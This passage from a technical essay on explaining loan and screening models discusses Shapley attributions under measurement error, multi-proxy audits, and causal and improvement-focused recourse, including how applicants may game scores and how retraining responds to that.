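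FADO did better on 124 real randomised trials, where its estimates of the treatment effect had a correlation of 0.85 with the trials' own, compared with 0.96 for a network designed for that task. In an e-mail marketing experiment with added decoys, however, FADO estimated an effect of 1.03 for a noisy copy of the outcome and about zero for the e-mail itself. Flaxman and colleagues recommend FADO for ranking features, not for estimating the size of their effects. They also found that its least accurate estimates tended to be those that varied most when they resampled the data, so users can treat high variation as a rough warning of error.

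### Several noisy versions of the target

Sometimes the noisy quantity is the target. A shop that wants to know whether a customer likes jazz may have purchases, ratings and a label written by a language model, each distorted in its own way. *Auditing Multi-Proxy Explanations of Web User Preferences* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for each proxy and computes marginal Shapley values for each model. Each feature's value is a positive multiple of the attribution it would have for the real preference, plus a bias from that proxy.

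If more than half of the proxies are unbiased for a given feature and customer, and outside evidence puts them on a common scale, the median of the values is the correct share. Zhang and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the correct share if half or more of the proxies may be biased, because two different preferences can then produce the same data.

The audit also allows for small biases. Suppose three proxies give a feature shares of 0.05, 0.08 and 0.40, and the analyst believes that at least two are within 0.1 of the truth. The true share must then lie between −0.02 and 0.15. Because this range includes zero, the audit reports no sign. In simulations with correct assumptions about the bias, it reported a sign for 95–97% of the features that mattered and made no sign errors. On Amazon data, it could rarely report a sign.

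Agreement among the proxies doesn't prove that they are unbiased, since they may all be distorted in the same way. Zhang and colleagues make no causal claim, and their inputs are the recorded values. Their method would help a lender who has several imperfect measures of repayment, but not one whose problem is a noisy record of income.

### Recomputing the ranking under different assumptions

When nothing identifies the error or the graph, the lender can still find out how much they matter:

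1. Keep the trained predictor and the observed covariances of the records fixed.
2. List the causal graphs that people who know the subject consider possible.
3. Choose a plausible range of reliabilities for each record.
4. For each combination, work out the variances and responses of the true features. Discard it if any variance comes out negative.
5. Simulate the feature interventions, rank the features, and report where the order changes.

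Repeated measurements are a good source of data for the third step. If the lender records income twice for a few hundred applicants, with independent errors, the covariance of the two records estimates the variance of real income. Dividing this covariance by the variance of a single record gives the reliability. A sample of applicants with carefully verified incomes would also work.

The table applies the procedure to the lender's predictor, assuming the savings record is exact. Each cell lists two effects on the prediction, first the effect of one more unit of real income and then the effect of one more unit of real savings.

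| Reliability of recorded income | Income causes savings | Savings cause income | A common cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.800 | 0.265, 0.588 |
| 0.8 | 0.559, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.800 | 0.265, 0.588 |
| 0.6 | 0.657, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.800 | 0.265, 0.588 |
| 0.5 | 0.735, 0.588 | 0.265, 0.800 | 0.265, 0.588 |

Income ranks first only if it causes savings and its record has a reliability below about 0.73. This threshold differs from the earlier ones because the predictor and the records stay fixed here, and only the analyst's assumptions about them change. If the lender is confident that the reliability lies between 0.5 and 0.7, measuring the error more precisely would not change the ranking, so the lender should instead find out whether income causes savings. If income is known to cause savings but the reliability could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.8, the analyst should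 report that the order of the two features is unknown.

The lender needs to choose the unit of comparison before the analysis. If the lender compares changes of one standard deviation in the true features instead of one unit, the ranking depends only on the graph. At every reliability in the table, income ranks first when it causes savings, and savings rank first under the other two graphs.

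## Correcting a record, changing a life, gaming a score

A rejected applicant may want to correct her file, earn more, or find the easiest way to get the lender's model to approve her. The table shows what each plan would change, assuming that income causes savings and that savings do not affect repayment.

| Action | Record | True feature | Prediction | Repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a typing error in recorded income | Changes | Same | Changes | Same |
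| Submit a forged payslip | Changes | Same | Rises | Same |
| Open credit accounts that she will never use | Changes | Changes | Rises, if the model rewards accounts | Same |
| Save more out of the same income | Changes | Changes | Rises | Same |
| Find a better-paid job | Changes | Changes | Rises | Rises |
| Pay off a private debt that no file mentions | Same | Changes | Same | Rises |

The correction and the forgery are both measurement interventions. They differ only in whether the record moves towards the truth or away from it.

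The dummy accounts come from *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026). Researchers call an action "gaming" if it raises the prediction without improving the target. Forging a record can do this, but the dummy accounts really exist, so a lender who checked the file would find it accurate. Opening them changes a real feature of the applicant but not her ability to repay. By this definition, even saving more counts as gaming in the constructed example, although it isn't dishonest.

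The lender's model can make gaming the easier choice for an applicant. One more unit of real savings raises the model's prediction by 0.588, and one more unit of real income raises it by 0.735. If a unit of savings takes less than 0.8 times as much effort as a unit of income, adding savings is her easiest route to approval, but it doesn't make her more likely to repay.

### True to the model or true to the data

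Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, tested whether marginal or conditional Shapley values would help loan applicants more. Using data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, they trained a logistic regression to predict default from features such as age, number of open bank accounts and amount requested. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. For each ranking, they set up to ten features to their averages, one after another in ranked order, and recorded the predicted log-odds of default after each step. The log-odds fell much further with the marginal ranking.

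The test's design favours marginal values. A logistic regression is linear on the log-odds scale, so setting a feature to its average removes exactly its marginal share. With any loan data, the marginal ranking would therefore give the largest possible fall after any number of edits, and a conditional ranking could at best equal it.

The test also doesn't show what would happen if an applicant changed her circumstances. Each step edits one input and leaves the others unchanged, and some of the edits, such as giving her an average age, are impossible in real life. Suppose both of an applicant's records at the constructed lender are one unit below average. The test would edit savings first, for a gain of 0.588. One more unit of real income would raise her prediction by more than that, and would also make her more likely to repay. If she took the ranking as advice, she would try to save more,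 even though a better-paid job would help her more.

Chen and colleagues also report an experiment in which conditional values did better than marginal ones. They took gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 out of 1,000 genes, plus noise. They then fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40 genes because it shares credit with genes that the lasso left out. When they used an elastic net, which spreads its weights over correlated genes, marginal values shared the credit as well.

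Chen and colleagues conclude that the choice depends on the application. Marginal values are "true to the model" and suit a bank's decision, while conditional values are "true to the data" and suit biological discovery. They are right that no single choice suits every purpose, but an applicant planning a change needs the effect of a feature intervention, which neither option provides. The biologist also needs more than conditional values, because these can produce a shortlist of genes for the laboratory but also give credit to genes that are merely correlated with a cause.

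### Advice that improves the outcome

Recourse methods differ in which intervention they consider and in what they try to change. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, separate acceptance, a favourable prediction, from improvement, a favourable value of the real target. They compare three methods, which match the three questions about a single variable:

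- A counterfactual explanation finds the closest set of inputs that the predictor would accept. This is a measurement intervention.
- Causal recourse, the method of *Algorithmic Recourse*, finds the cheapest real action that is likely to lead to acceptance. It uses the effect of a feature intervention on the prediction.
- Improvement-focused recourse finds the cheapest real action that is likely to improve the target. It uses the effect of a feature intervention on Y.

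Their example is a hospital that admits visitors whom a model classifies as free of Covid. In the simulated population, half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection in 95% of cases. The fitted model admits everyone without symptoms. The cost function assigns 0.1 to suppressing symptoms and 0.5 to vaccination, so the causal recourse recommendation for rejected visitors is to take something like cough drops. They are then all admitted, though their infections are unchanged, and the model's accuracy on them falls from 95% to 5%.

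Improvement-focused recourse solves a different problem:

minimise cost(a) subject to P(Y = 1 after a | do(a), what is known about the person) ≥ γ

where a is the action and γ is the required probability of improvement. Only causes of the target can satisfy the condition, so the method recommends vaccination. If the hospital has only the causal graph, it estimates the probability for a group of people who share the characteristics that the action cannot affect. In the example no such characteristic is available, and the probability is 91% for everyone.

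With the full structural equations, the hospital can also use the visitor's symptoms. An unvaccinated visitor with symptoms is almost certainly infected, which is the usual outcome without a vaccine. In these equations, a person who has the usual outcome without the vaccine also has the usual outcome with it, which is being free of Covid, so her probability of being free of Covid after vaccination is 99.5%. This higher figure depends on her noise term staying the same, which, as Plečko and colleagues argue, is often unrealistic.

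A probability of improvement also gives a minimum probability of acceptance, η, if the predictor's average score after the action equals γ. Accepted people have scores of at most 1 and rejected people have scores of at most the threshold t, so γ ≤ η + (1 − η)t. Rearranging gives

η ≥ (γ − t) / (1 − t)

With γ = 0.95 and t = 0.5, at least 90% of those who follow the advice will be accepted. König and colleagues prove that an ordinary optimal predictor meets the condition for group-level advice if there are no hidden common causes and the training data cover the cases the action produces.

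Measurement error breaks this link. At the constructed lender, a rise in real income raises the repayment score more than it raises the average prediction, so an applicant can improve enough to deserve the loan and still be rejected. The lender would have to calculate acceptance separately by simulating the new records.

König and colleagues tested the methods on simulated people, with the true causal model available. The table shows results for versions that use the full structural equations and aim for a 95% probability of success, except for counterfactual explanations, which have no such setting.

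| Task | Method | Improved | Accepted by original model | Accepted by refitted models | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming skill | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 66% | 0.11 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Counterfactual explanation | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
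| Covid screening | Causal recourse | 0% | 100% | 99% | 0.54 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |
| All features are causes | Counterfactual explanation | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| All features are causes | Causal recourse | 49% | 100% | 67% | 2.44 |
| All features are causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |

In the programming task, causal recourse recommended polishing a profile on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Improvement-focused recourse recommended getting a degree or gaining experience, which had an assigned cost about a hundred times higher. The researchers chose the costs, so the size of that gap means little, but real improvement will often be harder than gaming the score.

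Gaming the score is impossible in the last task, yet only about half of those who followed the acceptance-focused advice improved. That advice is meant to get people just past a threshold of 50%, where they have only about an even chance of a good outcome.

König and colleagues conclude that other models fitted to the same data are unlikely to accept people who follow acceptance-focused advice. Their Covid results conflict with this conclusion, because refitted models accepted nearly everyone who had followed it. Those models were also fitted to data collected before anyone had acted on the advice, so this is a mild test of what happens when a lender retrains.

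### Features that do not move independently

Many recourse methods assume that a person can change each feature without affecting the others. Plečko and colleagues give a counterexample in which a lender approves anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. Spending rises by α for each extra unit of income. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 is 0.5 short of the threshold.

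An analyst who assumes independent features tells her to earn 0.5 more. But a rise of δ in income widens the gap by only (1 − α)δ, so she needs

δ = 1 / (2(1 − α))

If α is 0.6, her income must rise by 1.25, and the recommended rise of 0.5 would leave the gap at 0.7. If α is 1 or more, no rise in income will get her the loan.

The assumption can also make a goal look harder than it is. Suppose an applicant to the constructed lender needs to raise her prediction by 0.735. An analyst who counts only the weight of 0.265 on recorded income would tell her to earn 2.78 units more. One unit is enough on average, because earning more also increases her savings.

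### Retraining after people respond

If many people follow the same advice, their new records enter the training data and can change the model. Suppose every applicant to the constructed lender adds the same amount to her savings without becoming more likely to repay. Retraining leaves the weights unchanged but lowers the model's constant term by exactly what the extra savings had added to each score, so nobody gains. If the added amounts vary, with a variance of 1 and no relation to income, savings also become a worse guide to income. The weight on savings then falls from 0.588 to 0.238, and the weight on recorded income rises from 0.265 to 0.405.

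In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) ask when advice remains valid after this process. They imagine a company that screens applicants for software jobs with a model that favors both a master's degree and GitHub activity. The degree teaches people to program, so later models will probably still favor it. But software can generate daily GitHub activity, and if enough applicants use such software, later models will learn to give that activity no weight.

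They call advice valid only if the best retrained model accepts everyone whose new features the old model would have accepted, whatever the mix of old and new data. They prove that, when there are no hidden common causes, advice can fail only if it tells people to change an effect of the target, such as GitHub activity, or if the system uses such an effect to decide whom to advise and what to recommend.

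The second problem can undermine advice to change a genuine cause. In one example, people with a degree are qualified if their autonomy, which nobody observes, exceeds 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. People without a degree need more than 0.55. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while people without one are active if and only if they are qualified. The company rejects people with neither a degree nor activity, so everyone it rejects has an autonomy below 0.55.

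If they then get degrees, only 18% will be qualified, compared with 55% of those who already had one. The two groups look identical in the new data. Once 20% of the data come from people who followed the advice, only 43% of the combined group are qualified, and the retrained model rejects everyone in it. A method that required a high probability of improvement for each individual would not have recommended the degree, because it would have used the missing GitHub activity to calculate the 18%.

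König and colleagues prove that advice to change only causes remains valid in some common settings, such as when the relationships are linear with additive noise that stays the same, or when the relevant noise is redrawn before the next decision. They also simulated retraining on data, a third of which came from people who had followed advice. In a college admissions model fitted to real grade data, acceptance fell by nearly 80% for counterfactual explanations and causal recourse. It did not change for improvement-focused recourse, either in that model or in five artificial settings.

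The direction of this result is convincing, but its size depends on the set-up. Each setting had one cause and one effect, and the researchers made the effect easier to change, so the acceptance-focused methods always recommended changing the effect. The study did not observe how real students respond to the advice.

Avasarala and colleagues follow the process over many rounds. In each round, people choose the action that best balances a higher score against the effort it takes, and the lender then retrains its model on their responses. A model is stable if retraining on the responses it causes returns the same model. Higher values of a parameter κ make actions easier, so people respond more strongly.

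They tried two ways of reaching a stable model on a simulated loan dataset with seven features and on records of 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, condensed to six features. Retraining fully in each round settled quickly on the Taiwanese data at every κ, but it never settled on the simulated data when κ was 5, 10 or 15. Adjusting the weights slightly in each round led to steadily smaller changes on both datasets, though not always small enough to meet the stopping rule. Their theorem guarantees convergence only for κ up to about 0.00000001, so it is almost no help in realistic cases. The stable model's advantage over one that ignored people's responses grew with κ.

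The failure to settle may result from the model's assumptions. In the equations, everyone responds to a given set of weights with the same action, and the scoring rule has no constant term. If it had one, retraining could adjust that term to offset a shift that is the same for everyone, as in the savings example, and the weights would hardly change.

Avasarala and colleagues also write that their approach reduces the incentive to game, but they don't report how much of the response in their experiments was gaming and how much was improvement. The Taiwanese outcomes are default probabilities from a logistic regression on the same six features, not observed repayments. A formula determines how those probabilities change with people's actions.

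Yan, Gupta and Lipton (2023) argue in *Discovering Optimal Scoring Mechanisms in Causal Strategic Prediction* that a model, such as a lender's, need not ignore every effect of its target. In their example of admission to doctoral programmes, recommendation letters are an effect of research ability, and one way to get better letters is to become a better researcher.

In the simplest version of their model, a feature X₁ raises ability Y, which raises a score X₂, each one for one. Applicants can also raise X₂ directly, through coaching. Their effort is limited so that the squares of the two changes add up to 1. If the university looks only at X₂, applicants raise X₁ by 0.71, which raises ability by 0.71, and add another 0.71 to X₂ through coaching. If it looks only at X₁, ability rises by 1. Rewarding X₂ therefore still produces most of the improvement, and X₂ may be a much better predictor.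 This result depends on how effort is limited, however. If the effort needed were proportional to each change, and coaching took less effort than learning, applicants judged on X₂ would put all their effort into coaching.

### Choosing the intervention

An engineer debugging a model should change its inputs directly. If one branch enters monthly incomes instead of yearly ones, editing that entry reproduces the fault, and the causes of income are irrelevant. Marginal Shapley values suit this task.

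Someone who contests a decision usually needs a measurement intervention as well. If an entry is wrong, the lender can rerun the model with the verified value. The lender can also use an estimate of how much of the prediction comes from error to choose which entries to check first. Sometimes the entry is right but the person thinks it should not count. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup imagine a visitor who is refused entry to an event partly because of her country of origin. She can't change her origin, but learning that the predicted risk would be lower for another country gives her grounds to object. To show that her origin affects the prediction through other entries, she would need a feature intervention.

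Advising a person on what to change in her life requires a feature intervention, because she will live with all the consequences of the change. The adviser should estimate its effect on both the prediction and the target, since she wants the loan and needs to be able to repay it. Estimating the effect by editing her file can even give the wrong sign, as it did for the patient's breakfast. König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup recommend stating the chance of acceptance as a probability and naming the group it applies to, such as people with the same postcode. A lender that can't estimate these effects can still say which entries lowered the score, but it shouldn't present them as things to change.

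Learning what makes people repay requires knowing how intervening on a feature changes repayment itself. Unlike the change in the prediction, this effect does not depend on the quality of the records.

Yan and colleagues show that people's responses to a scoring rule can supply some of the missing causal knowledge. An institution changes its rule repeatedly and observes how features and outcomes shift. For one class of costs, it can recover the whole causal graph in as many rounds as there are variables. This assumes no hidden common causes, that the institution already knows which variables are directly linked, and that people understand the causal graph and respond optimally. A lender that tried this would be experimenting on its applicants, some of whom would spend money and effort on changes that the next rule no longer rewards.
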